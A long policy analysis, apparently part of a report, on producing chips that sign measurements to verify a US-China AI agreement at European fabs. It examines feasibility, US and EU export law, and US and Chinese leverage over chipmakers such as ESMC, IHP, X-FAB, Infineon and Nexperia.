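Signing infrequent measurements would be easy. If an elliptic-curve signature takes about five million clock cycles on a small processor, a 25 MHz chip could sign in a fifth of a second, which is fast enough for a power reading every second. It could also sign temperature readings, the state of a door seal or the output of tamper sensors on an enclosure. The chip could hold keys too, for example to approve a firmware update only after checking signatures from both governments. Such approvals might be needed a few times a year.

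A chip made in these older processes could not handle fast data links. Basilisk runs at 62 MHz at its normal voltage, and its link to other chips carries 62 megabits a second. A link between AI chips at 100 gigabytes a second carries nearly 13,000 times as much. The fast transistors in IHP's process might receive such a signal, but the ordinary logic behind them would be too slow to process it. At Basilisk's speed, a simple SHA-256 circuit handles 62 megabytes a second, so the chip would need about 1,600 of them to keep up with the link. If each took 15,000 gates, they would fill about 300 mm², nine times Basilisk's area, for a single link. Commercial design software would improve on this, but Scheffler and colleagues estimate that their open tools already come within 50% of it on both speed and area.

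A designer might avoid part of the problem by sampling. Suppose a faster, untrusted device fingerprints all the traffic in 64-kilobyte blocks, and the trusted chip copies random blocks and checks their fingerprints. At 62 megabytes a second, the chip could check about 1,000 blocks in just over a second. If the operator had falsified 1% of the fingerprints, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The method would fail if the untrusted device could tell which blocks the chip would check, and it would rarely catch an operator who falsified only one block in a billion. The chip would also have to capture each block it copies at full speed, which is difficult to engineer.

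### IHP as a pilot producer

IHP does not appear to publish the capacity of its pilot line, but a first batch of signing chips would be small. The second HEP chip measures 13.7 mm², so a 200 mm wafer would produce about 1,740 working chips at 80% yield. Making one signing chip for every eight AI chips attributed to China would take about 80 wafers. Doing the same for all AI chips worldwide would take about 1,450 wafers, which is a lot for a line meant for prototypes and small series. A finished chip with its own memory and random number generator would require somewhat more wafers.

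A pilot at IHP could start sooner than production at a commercial fab. The HEP consortium went from defining its chip to working silicon within two years, according to RISC-V International. Inspectors from both countries could practise on a real production line at IHP, which has fewer commercial customers to protect than the fabs at Crolles or Dresden. Beijing might still question IHP's independence from the German state, which funds it, and could point out that Hensoldt Cyber, part of a German defence group, was an associated partner in HEP.

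If the pilot succeeded, X-FAB could make the chip in volume. Its cells and layout rules differ from IHP's, so the engineers would have to produce a new layout. X-FAB would also have to open its confidential PDK to both governments. A laboratory could then check the new version by giving it and the IHP chips the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This would expose most accidental errors, but it would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret input.

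## What can Washington control at a European fab that no American owns?

European ownership protects a fab from orders sent through an American head office, but US export law can still apply because of the machines the fab uses. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that a company has no duties under that law if its goods and activities fall outside the law's scope. For a chip made in Germany by a company with no American owner, this usually depends on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology or tools.

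### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024) lists several versions of the rule in a table, each with a condition about how the product was made. Under the broadest versions, a chip meets the condition if an essential machine in the fab is itself the product of certain American technology or software. Test machines count, and the listed technology includes fairly ordinary chipmaking know-how, so one American tester or one twenty-year-old American etching machine would be enough. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply so much of the industry's equipment that probably no fab in Europe could show that it had no such machine.

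Some versions of the rule apply only to certain products. The one for advanced computing covers powerful AI chips and the equipment that contains them, so it leaves out a small security chip. Another covers goods that the United States controls for national security reasons, if they are going to China or certain other countries and depend on more sensitive American technology. That version normally wouldn't cover a chip that only signs statements, because US encryption controls exempt authentication, but it might cover a guarantee processor, which encrypts data to keep them secret.

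The rule covers "any item", whatever its type, if the seller knows that a company marked "footnote 1" or "footnote 4" on the Entity List is a party to the sale, or that the item will go into equipment that such a company makes or buys. Huawei is marked footnote 1, and various Chinese supercomputing and AI chip organisations are marked footnote 4. The rule also covers any item for use in a supercomputer in China.

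A German fab could therefore sell a simple signing chip without a US licence to a Chinese ministry that is not on the Entity List, provided the ministry did not install it. Installing it could make it part of a supercomputer, which US rules define as a system with at least 200 petaflops of single-precision computing power, or 100 of double-precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the single-precision figure, so most data centres worth monitoring would qualify. The seller would know from the agreement where the chips were going, and so would need a licence under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A power sensor in the building's electricity supply might not need one, since it is arguably not part of the computer. A guarantee processor sealed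 in with a Huawei AI chip would need a licence whatever the size of the data centre.

Even sending sample chips to China for inspection could require a US licence. The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences would be an obvious laboratory to take them apart, but Washington put it on the Entity List with footnote 4 in December 2022.

All of this applies equally to a 130 nm chip from IHP and a 22 nm chip from ESMC, so Beijing would gain nothing under this rule by choosing an older process or a different European owner.

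### The 16/14 nm threshold

A January 2025 rule does distinguish between fabs by the manufacturing process they use. After the Sophgo affair, BIS wanted foundries to find out what they were making and for whom. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled AI chip for data centres (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025).

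ESMC's 16/12 nm processes meet both descriptions because they use FinFETs, which are non-planar. Its 28/22 nm processes use planar transistors and fall outside, as do Infineon's 65 nm line, X-FAB's processes at 110 nm and above, and IHP's at 130 nm. The FD-SOI processes at Crolles and GlobalFoundries Dresden also use planar transistors and are no denser than 18 nm.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways, according to the Korean trade newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). It can use a designer that the US government has approved or authorised, or it can verify that the finished chip is below the default limit of 30 billion transistors. A packaging company on a US-approved list can also verify this. A verification chip would pass easily. Basilisk, the Linux-capable processor that IHP made, has about 11 million transistors, counting four per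 gate.

For more than a year it was unclear how far the foundry rule still applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme published a day before the foundry rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, complained in August 2026 that this announcement had left foundries' duties ambiguous. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. The change took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

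Counting transistors no longer helps if the designer is located in China or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there, so only the approved or authorised route remains, which means asking Washington. If a Chinese institute were the official designer of a 12 nm verification chip, or perhaps even a co-designer, ESMC would have to treat the chip as a data-centre AI processor unless the US government decided otherwise. A German designer such as Fraunhofer could still use the transistor count. The parties therefore have a legal reason, as well as technical ones, to stay at 28/22 nm, where both countries' engineers can be named as designers.

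### Parts, software, listings and tariffs

Washington can also put pressure on a fab even if it has no jurisdiction over the fab's chips. American machines need American spare parts, and the toolmakers' own engineers often maintain the machines. US export rules apply directly to the parts and to much of the engineers' work. In October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory chipmaker, within days of new US controls. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory chipmaker, lost its American suppliers when Washington put it on the Entity List in October 2018, and its new fab had all but stopped within a few months.

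Washington can cut off access to design software even faster. In late May 2025 BIS told the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in early July, after a trade deal. Siemens EDA, which has its head office in Oregon, restricted Chinese customers' access even though its parent company is German. Users unlock this software with digital keys that expire, and BIS (2024) clarified that export controls cover such keys. A fab needs less of this software once the masks exist, but correcting the chip would require it again. IHP's open design kit would help, because engineers can use it with open tools that no supplier can switch off.

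Putting a European chipmaker on the Entity List would be an extraordinary step against an ally, though the threat alone might be enough. The list is partly a political instrument. *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington held back from adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others while it tried to contain tensions with Beijing. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion of its AI chip controls could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export system. European governments would have to consider those penalties if Washington accused a fab of evasion.

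Tariffs would affect the companies unequally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September 2026 that a broad tariff on semiconductors was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. TSMC is building in Arizona and X-FAB has its fab in Texas, so both might qualify for an exemption, but they could also lose it. IHP sells too little for a tariff to matter.

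### How Washington moved the Netherlands

The best-documented case of American pressure on a European chip company concerns ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits on wafers. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send one of its most advanced machines, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, to China. The first Trump administration objected. The Dutch government did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019, and ASML never shipped the machine.

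The Biden administration then asked for limits on somewhat older machines. It reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, and Dutch licence requirements took effect that September. In October 2023 Washington claimed control over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under a provision that covers machines with any American content. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both models in September 2024. Washington took six years to get most of what it wanted, and the Dutch government made most of the decisions under its own law. Beijing could read this as evidence that European governments eventually give way. The episode also suggests that a dispute over verification chips would begin with a long negotiation, unless Washington considered it urgent enough to act alone.

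Congress is now considering a faster method, the MATCH Act. This bipartisan bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If allies did not adopt matching controls, the United States could impose its own on their companies, including on spare parts for machines already delivered. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Dutch members of parliament have backed their government's opposition, and describes a plan to attach the bill to the annual defence budget law. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8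 December that the bill might be delayed until 2027.

The bill concerns machines in China, so it would not apply to a fab in Dresden. But European fabs also print their wafers on ASML machines. If Congress established that it could forbid ASML to service a customer, a later law could bar ASML from servicing a European fab, which would then lose Dutch service engineers as well as American ones.

### If Washington stopped supplies in a crisis

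Suppose relations collapse and Washington forbids American companies to supply any fab still making verification chips for China. Nobody has tried this on a European fab, so the times that follow are estimates.

ESMC would probably stop first, within days, long before any machine broke down. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders as soon as the 2020 rule came out, and it has far more to lose in the United States now. If the order allowed a transition period, as the Huawei rule did, ESMC might keep delivering chips already in production for up to four months. A young fab also depends heavily on its toolmakers, whose engineers are still adjusting the machines.

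Infineon's managers would also feel the pressure within days, although the 65 nm line in Dresden could perhaps run for one to three months on the spare parts and materials a fab keeps in stock. The company as a whole uses American design software and employs many engineers in the United States. It would be unlikely to put those at risk for a small order, and would probably suspend the work within a week or two unless the German government told it to continue. If Infineon bought any verification chips from TSMC, that supply would end when TSMC stopped providing them.

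X-FAB could keep producing wafers for longer, possibly six months or more, because its processes run on older machines that its own technicians can often repair with second-hand parts. Materials could run short sooner, because American companies are leading suppliers of the pads and slurries that polish wafers flat between layers. Washington could apply pressure more quickly through X-FAB's Texas fab. But that fab is a modest part of the group, and a verification order could be worth a few per cent of the company's annual revenue, so X-FAB's managers would have a harder choice than Infineon's.

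IHP belongs to the German state of Brandenburg and has no American fab, so Washington would have to go through the governments that own and fund it. That might take weeks or months, and they could refuse. But IHP runs a pilot line, which may have only one machine for each step where a large fab has several. If that machine fails, the whole line stops until a part arrives, so without American help IHP might run for a year or stop in the second week.

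X-FAB or IHP could probably finish a batch that was already on the line, while a batch at ESMC might sit half-made in Dresden.

### What a licence would have to promise

The agreement would need an American licence or exemption before the first chip went into a large Chinese data centre. An ordinary licence would not reassure Beijing, since BIS can suspend or revoke one without notice. Washington has withdrawn open-ended permission too. In October 2023 it gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix indefinite permission to bring American equipment into their fabs in China. In August 2025 it announced that the permission would end that December, and the companies had to ask for annual approvals.

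An older case is a closer parallel because it involved a European manufacturer and an international agreement. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Airbus needed US licences to sell airliners to Iran Air because the aircraft contained American parts. Iran Air ordered about 100 and received three before President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and the Treasury revoked the licences. The rest were not delivered, even though international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits and France, Germany and Britain all opposed the American decision.

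A useful exemption would therefore have to cover much more than shipping the chip. It would define the chip by its agreed layout, so that nobody could later reclassify it, and include corrected versions that both governments had approved. It would allow delivery to supercomputers, to Huawei and other listed companies whose equipment the chip had to monitor, and to the laboratories that inspect it. It would also have to explicitly protect the fab's access to spare parts, materials, software keys and the work of American engineers, because Washington could otherwise stop production without breaching the exemption.

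The notice period matters more than the exemption's stated length. If wafer processing takes up to three months, and packaging, testing and key loading take another two, six months' notice would give China time to order and receive a last batch. Washington would probably want an exception for emergencies, but that is when Beijing would need the promised notice. A compromise might let Washington halt new orders at once but require it to let the fab finish and deliver those already accepted.

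No wording could make the promise unbreakable. Under US law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and a president can drop an executive agreement even more easily. Beijing would have to rely on what Washington would lose by breaking its word. The agreement could let China suspend its own reporting, after the notice period, if the United States cut off the supply. It could also require both countries to draw their chips from the same batches, so that an order to stop the line would leave American data centres short too. Washington would dislike the first clause, because a dispute over spare parts could then end the monitoring of China's AI.

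## Would the EU and Germany let the chips be exported to China?

Even with an American licence, sending a verification chip from Dresden to China would have to comply with EU and German export law. Suppose that a Dresden fab has made a batch of chips, a German company has packaged and tested them, and a Chinese ministry wants to install them in a government data centre. The main law is the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), which requires a licence to export anything on a common list of dual-use goods and lets governments require one for some unlisted goods. In Germany, the export office BAFA, which answers to the economics ministry, issues the licences.

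### Is the chip on the control list?

The EU's export control list has more than 1,800 entries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on export licensing. The latest version took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master*. A verification chip might fall under the entries for encryption or for advanced chips.

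The encryption entry covers products that use cryptography to keep data confidential, but it exempts authentication and digital signatures. The list, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), defines authentication to include "verifying the origin or content of a message". A chip that signs power readings does this, so it should be exempt, as should a network tap that only computes and signs fingerprints. A guarantee processor would need a licence because it encrypts the AI chip's traffic.

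The exemption depends on everything a chip can do, including functions its owner never uses. OpenTitan, the open design behind Fraunhofer's security chip, includes a circuit for AES encryption, so BAFA would probably treat the chip as an encryption product. The HEP chip from IHP also has an AES circuit and raises the same problem. If an agreement needed only signatures, the designers could avoid a lot of paperwork by leaving out general encryption.

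The entries for advanced chips are changing faster. In 2025 the EU began adding its own "500-series" controls to those it had agreed with other countries, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. They cover high-performance chips such as reprogrammable logic devices (ESU, *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*), and AEB reports that the November 2026 update lengthened the list of chips. A small signing chip would probably fall well short of the performance these controls target.

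A prototype tap, however, could fall under the older, internationally agreed export controls, because engineers often test a design on a reprogrammable chip first. These controls cover reprogrammable chips that can send or receive at least 500 gigabits a second, and a single 100-gigabyte-per-second link carries 800. A custom chip that did the same job would fall outside these controls because it can't be reprogrammed.

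Even a simple chip could end up on the list by accident. The list covers many microcontrollers and memory chips rated to work above 125 °C, unless they are for civilian cars or trains. X-FAB advertises its flash memory for use at up to 175 °C. A chip in a data centre doesn't need to work at such high temperatures, so the designers should rate the finished chip for 125 °C or below.

### Who decides, and on what grounds?

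An exporter can ask BAFA to confirm in writing that a particular shipment needs no licence. If the chip is on the list, the exporter needs either an individual licence or a general authorisation, which lets any qualifying company export certain goods to certain countries.

The EU has eight general authorisations. The broadest, EU001, covers exports of most listed goods to ten destinations, including the United States but not China. EU005 includes China, but only for some telecommunications equipment. EU008 covers encryption products to all destinations except those on a list of excluded countries, which includes China. The Council of the European Union lengthened that list while negotiating the regulation in 2020.

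The same guarantee processor could therefore go to an American data centre under EU001 with little more than a registration, while a shipment to China would first need BAFA's approval. Beijing would have good reason to object to this difference in an agreement between equals. Germany could remove it by requiring the same licence for both countries, or by approving both sets of shipments in advance.

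BAFA would have to consider Germany's international obligations, any sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk that someone might divert the chips to another use. The Chinese ministry would normally have to sign a statement of how it would use them. EU governments regularly license sensitive exports to China, which was the top destination for individual licences in 2024, at €9.6 billion or 36% of the total by value, according to the Commission's licensing report. They issued 18,549 individual licences in total that year and reported 487 refusals of all kinds. But verification chips would be unusual and politically important, so German ministers would probably decide whether BAFA grants the licence.

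Other EU governments could also interfere, depending on the chips' route. If the finished chips were in France when the German exporter applied for an individual licence, BAFA would have to consult France. France would have 10 working days to object, and its objection would bind BAFA. Packaging the chips in a second EU country would therefore give that country a veto, which is a good reason to keep them in Germany. If the chips left through a Dutch port, customs could hold them for 10 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases, while the Netherlands raised its concerns with BAFA, which would make the final decision.

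### Military use and the arms embargo

Some legal risk would remain even if the chip were kept off the list. BAFA can demand a licence for any dual-use item that may help someone develop nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. An exporter who knows of such a use must report it. Some other countries also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect it. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists Austria and Italy among them, but not Germany, France or the Netherlands.

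This could be a serious obstacle, because the data centres that most need monitoring may also do military work, like the supercomputer with Phytium processors that reportedly simulated missiles. A chip that only signs reports about such a machine does not help design a missile, but a guarantee processor that handles all the machine's data might count as part of the machine. The agreement would need to address this, since a licence limited to purely civilian data centres would exclude some of those that most need monitoring.

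A separate rule covers military use in countries under an arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China dates from June 1989, when European leaders meeting in Madrid condemned the "brutal repression" there in a declaration reproduced in the Latvian foreign ministry's *ieroču tirdzniecības aizliegums*. EU members have never agreed on what the embargo covers, according to GRIP's *China*, and each government interprets it for itself.

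The Madrid declaration probably does not trigger the rule. The regulation counts an embargo only if it is based on a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN resolution. The declaration is none of these, though a government that wanted to stop the chips could try to argue otherwise. The rule also mainly covers putting goods into weapons or other military equipment, or using them to develop or make such equipment. Installing a power sensor in a ministry's data centre would be a very different use.

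Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act gives the economics ministry a broader power to restrict a single transaction by order if it sees a danger to the country's security or foreign relations. The order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with a regulation. The ministry used this power when it took control of Gazprom Germania. Germany could therefore block exports of even the simplest signing chip, but only if the government deliberately decided to.

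### Inspection as a second export

The inspectors might take technical information to China that is more sensitive than the chips. The regulation treats technical information as a dual-use item, so emailing a controlled file to Beijing counts as an export. So does putting it on a server that people in China can open, or reading it out over the telephone. A Chinese inspector who flew home with the file on a laptop could legally be the exporter, and would then need a licence from BAFA.

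Different rules apply to what the inspector learns inside the fab. Explaining a process to a visitor from outside the EU counts as technical assistance. Technical assistance for listed goods needs a licence only if BAFA has warned of a weapons-related or military use, or if the company knows of such a use and BAFA then decides to require a licence. A Chinese engineer could therefore lawfully watch a production step in Dresden but need a licence to send the measurements home. An inspection team would be much less useful if it could not consult its own laboratories.

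How much information the controls cover depends on the fab. In general, they apply to know-how "required" for developing, producing or using listed goods, meaning the know-how responsible for the features that put those goods on the list. If a chip is listed because of its encryption, an ordinary recipe for etching 22 nm transistors generally would not count, because the recipe does not provide the encryption. The recipe might still be a trade secret, which the fab's owner could choose whether to share.

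Some know-how itself needs an export licence. The list covers technology for making the silicon-on-insulator wafers on which FD-SOI chips depend. GlobalFoundries and STMicroelectronics buy these wafers from suppliers such as Soitec, so inspectors at their fabs would not need to see how the wafers are made, but they would have to check them some other way. The list also covers technology for silicon-germanium transistors that work at 31.8 GHz or above, and IHP's are much faster than that. IHP could make a verification chip without these transistors, but inspectors would still see the equipment and recipes for them on the same production line.

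Information in the public domain is exempt from export controls, so an open chip design could be sent to Beijing freely, as could IHP's open process design kit. GlobalFoundries' confidential kit would not be exempt, which gives the parties another reason to prefer open designs.

Chinese laboratories would also need good microscopes to compare finished chips with the layout. Since November 2025 the EU list has included some scanning electron microscopes built for imaging chips. Exporting one to China would require another licence, so the parties might prefer a shared laboratory in Germany.

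### What EU subsidies add

The EU attaches conditions when it approves German aid for chip fabs. ESMC, for example, agreed to reserve support and capacity for smaller European companies and to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany. These conditions would hardly affect verification chips, but ESMC, GlobalFoundries and X-FAB must also put EU orders first in a shortage, which could delay the chips.

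This duty takes effect only in a formal crisis. Under the European Chips Act, the EU's member states can declare one on the Commission's proposal when a serious shortage threatens critical sectors such as health or energy. The Commission can then order a subsidised fab to make certain chips first. Such an order overrides the fab's other contracts, and customers cannot claim damages for the resulting delays. The threshold for declaring a crisis is high, and the EU did not declare one in late 2025, when a Dutch government intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia set off a shortage that threatened to halt car factories.

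Even in a crisis, the delay might be short. If priority orders took half the capacity of GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab for a year, about 475,000 wafers would be left, and a full order of 3,700 would take less than 1% of them. But carmakers and other large customers would be competing for the same wafers, and a small order with no legal priority could easily have to wait behind theirs.

The EU could also restrict chip exports during a shortage under a separate, general export law. It did this with Covid vaccines in January 2021, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, even though the vaccines were civilian goods and Australia was a friendly country with a contract. Governments would have less reason to hold back verification chips, which no carmaker or hospital could use, but a hastily written ban might still cover all chips.

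The Chips Act is due for revision. In September 2025 all 27 EU governments signed a declaration calling for a second Act that would strengthen Europe's position in chip technology and secure the supply for critical sectors. Neither aim includes supplying the United States and China under an agreement between them. If Europe wanted that role, the revised Act could exempt a small reserved batch of verification chips from priority orders and export bans, with almost no effect on European industry.

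### Could the EU act independently of Washington?

The EU has its own reasons to be careful about exports to China. In 2023 the Commission named advanced chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies that posed the most sensitive security risks. A refusal from Berlin or Brussels would therefore not necessarily be meant to help the United States. In April 2024, the EU and the United States also agreed to bring their export-control priorities closer together.

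The European Commission updates the EU's common export control list, but national governments grant the licences. Most entries on the list come from international agreements that need every member's consent, and Russia has blocked new entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main group for dual-use goods. At least seven EU countries responded by making their own lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Germany did so through the Bundesregierung's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024), which added licence requirements for several new technologies. In 2025 the Commission moved items with wide national support onto the common list.

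A country can also require export licences for goods on another country's control list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) notes that the Commission published the lists together in July to allow this. If the Netherlands put a verification chip on its national list, BAFA would be allowed, but not obliged, to require a licence too, and only on grounds of public security or human rights.

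Some in Brussels want more central control over exports, partly because the Netherlands came under pressure over ASML. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies* explains that the Commission hopes to keep individual countries from facing such pressure alone. In January 2024 the Commission proposed a senior-level forum to coordinate export controls politically, and a Council working group still had the proposals on its agenda in April 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). Washington would have more trouble overturning a joint EU decision on verification chips than a German one, though a joint decision would also be harder to reach.

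The EU's main tool against foreign pressure is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It lets the EU answer economic threats with tariffs, limits on services and other measures. An American threat to cut off a Dresden fab unless Germany revoked a licence would fit the law's definition of coercion fairly well. The law would be harder to apply if Washington simply extended its export controls on China and the fab suffered as a result.

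The instrument is also slow. The Commission has about four months to examine a case, and the Council then normally has eight weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. The EU then negotiates before taking any countermeasure. ESMC might stop work within days of an American order, so the EU could use the instrument to punish the United States, but this would do little to save a delivery. The EU has also been reluctant to use it. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and President Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument. The EU had not used it when Trump dropped the threat a few days later.

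The EU's blocking statute against American sanctions has a longer and worse record. The EU extended it in August 2018 to cover the sanctions Trump was restoring against Iran. Total, Siemens and other large companies left Iran or cut back their business there anyway, because they had far more to lose in the United States. A German company that breaks the statute risks a fine of up to €500,000, which is trivial compared with losing its American customers.

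The courts have given the statute only moderate force. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company that cancels a contract may have to prove that obeying the sanctions was not its reason. But the court also allowed judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. GlobalFoundries or ESMC could easily make that argument.

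France, Germany and Britain also set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. The Commission could add American chip controls to the blocking statute within a few months, but the Iranian case suggests that few companies would change their behaviour. The EU can grant its own licence even if the United States objects, but it has no proven way of making a company use it.

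### A licence agreed in advance

A US-China agreement would not bind Germany unless Germany or the EU joined it in some form. A short separate agreement would be enough. Once ratified, it would become one of the international obligations that BAFA must consider when deciding on a licence. The EU would probably have to sign as well, because it largely controls trade policy and Germany could not promise on its own to keep exports open.

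The most suitable existing permit is a large project authorisation. It allows one exporter to send a type of goods to several named users for a specific project, so a single permit could cover many Chinese data centres. It lasts up to four years, or longer if the project justifies it, while ordinary licences usually last two. BAFA could grant it before the fab started the first wafer. The permit should name the approved chip design and later corrections to it, allow samples to go to Chinese laboratories, and cover the inspectors' reports and measurements. If the chips had to be packaged in another EU country, that country's government should consent at the start.

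A new general authorisation would be more convenient but would take longer. The Commission can add countries to an existing one, but it cannot create a new one without the European Parliament and the member states. It can also remove countries quickly. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on its delegated powers records that the Commission removed Russia from all EU general authorisations in May 2022, about ten weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Germany could issue a national general authorisation more easily, but it could also withdraw it on its own.

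BAFA can suspend or revoke any licence it has granted. German administrative law gives the holder some protection, because an authority can usually revoke a lawful licence only for a specific reason, such as changed circumstances that endanger the public interest, and may have to compensate the holder. BAFA can weaken this protection by including a right of revocation in the licence, so the parties should negotiate the wording of any such clause.

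EU sanctions against China could override the permit. All 27 governments would have to agree to them, which is usually slow, but they agreed on sanctions against Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine. If China attacked Taiwan, for example, the EU might well include chips in its sanctions. The separate agreement could include a request that the EU exempt verification chips in advance, on the ground that monitoring the other side's AI matters most in a crisis. European governments might accept that for simple signing chips. They would find it much harder to defend sending guarantee processors to a country under sanctions, even though those processors can also be used to restrain its data centres.

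## What leverage does China have over European chipmakers?

Customers in mainland China and Hong Kong buy nearly three times as much from Infineon as customers in the United States do. Beijing can threaten sales like these, and it controls materials and packaging plants that some European chipmakers need. Unlike Washington, it cannot stop a fab in Dresden by withholding machines and software. Beijing might use its leverage to protect the supply of verification chips, or to get someone to tamper with them.

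### How much do European chipmakers sell in China?

Infineon's fiscal year ends in September. Infineon's annual report for 2025 and Infineon's *Half-Year Financial Report 31 March 2026* (2026) give these sales figures, with Taiwan calculated from the totals for Greater China:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | First half of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China and Hong Kong | €4.06 billion (27%) | €4.21 billion (29%) | €2.07 billion (28%) |
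| Taiwan | €1.07 billion (7%) | €1.37 billion (9%) | €0.85 billion (11%) |
| United States | €1.63 billion (11%) | €1.51 billion (10%) | €0.77 billion (10%) |

Infineon's sales in mainland China and Hong Kong grew by 4% in fiscal 2025, while its sales everywhere else fell by 4%. In the first half of fiscal 2026, its Chinese sales grew by 4% again, but its total sales grew by 7%, helped by demand for power chips in AI data centres. Full-year revenue rose 12% to a record €16.4 billion, according to trend's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026), and Infineon expects its data-centre sales to rise from €2.2 billion to €4 billion in the next fiscal year. China's share of Infineon's sales could therefore shrink even if sales there don't fall.

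These figures are based on where Infineon sells its chips, which may differ from where people use them. For example, a factory in Shenzhen may put a chip into a charger that it ships to France. Beijing can push Chinese carmakers to replace a foreign chip once a local one exists, but blocking chips that go into exported goods would also hurt Chinese factories.

China has recently accounted for about a third of NXP's revenue, measured by shipping destination. ST reports sales both by shipping destination and by the location of the customer's head office. It ships more than half of its goods to the Asia-Pacific region, but customers with head offices there account for only about a third of sales. Chips for iPhones assembled in China, for example, count only towards the first figure. Much of X-FAB's exposure to China is indirect. Its largest customer, Melexis, is a Belgian designer of car sensors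 that shares major shareholders with X-FAB and sells many of its chips in China.

Chinese rivals are catching up, especially in simpler chips, and Beijing has encouraged its carmakers to buy from them. Infineon, NXP and ST have responded by moving some production to China, often through foundries there. This may protect their sales, but it also gives Beijing more factories it can stop. Each time a Chinese carmaker switches to a domestic chip, however, Beijing has fewer European sales to threaten. A verification agreement might last for decades, and much of China's leverage over sales could disappear in that time.

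Chinese regulators can put pressure on a chipmaker in other ways. In 2018 the American company Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion purchase of NXP because China's competition authority had not approved it. In 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory maker, and cited unspecified security risks.

### The Nexperia dispute

Beijing's best-known use of this kind of pressure involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple components. These parts are cheap, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia's largest factory is in Hamburg, but before the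 dispute over control of Nexperia, about 70% of the company's shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

The United States put Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, on its Entity List in December 2024. Nexperia's European managers were already trying to make the company less dependent on China, against the wishes of Zhang Xuezheng, who ran both companies. Court papers show that Zhang dismissed several managers (Dutch News, *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June*, 2025). He also ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced." On 29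 September the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on the list, including Nexperia.

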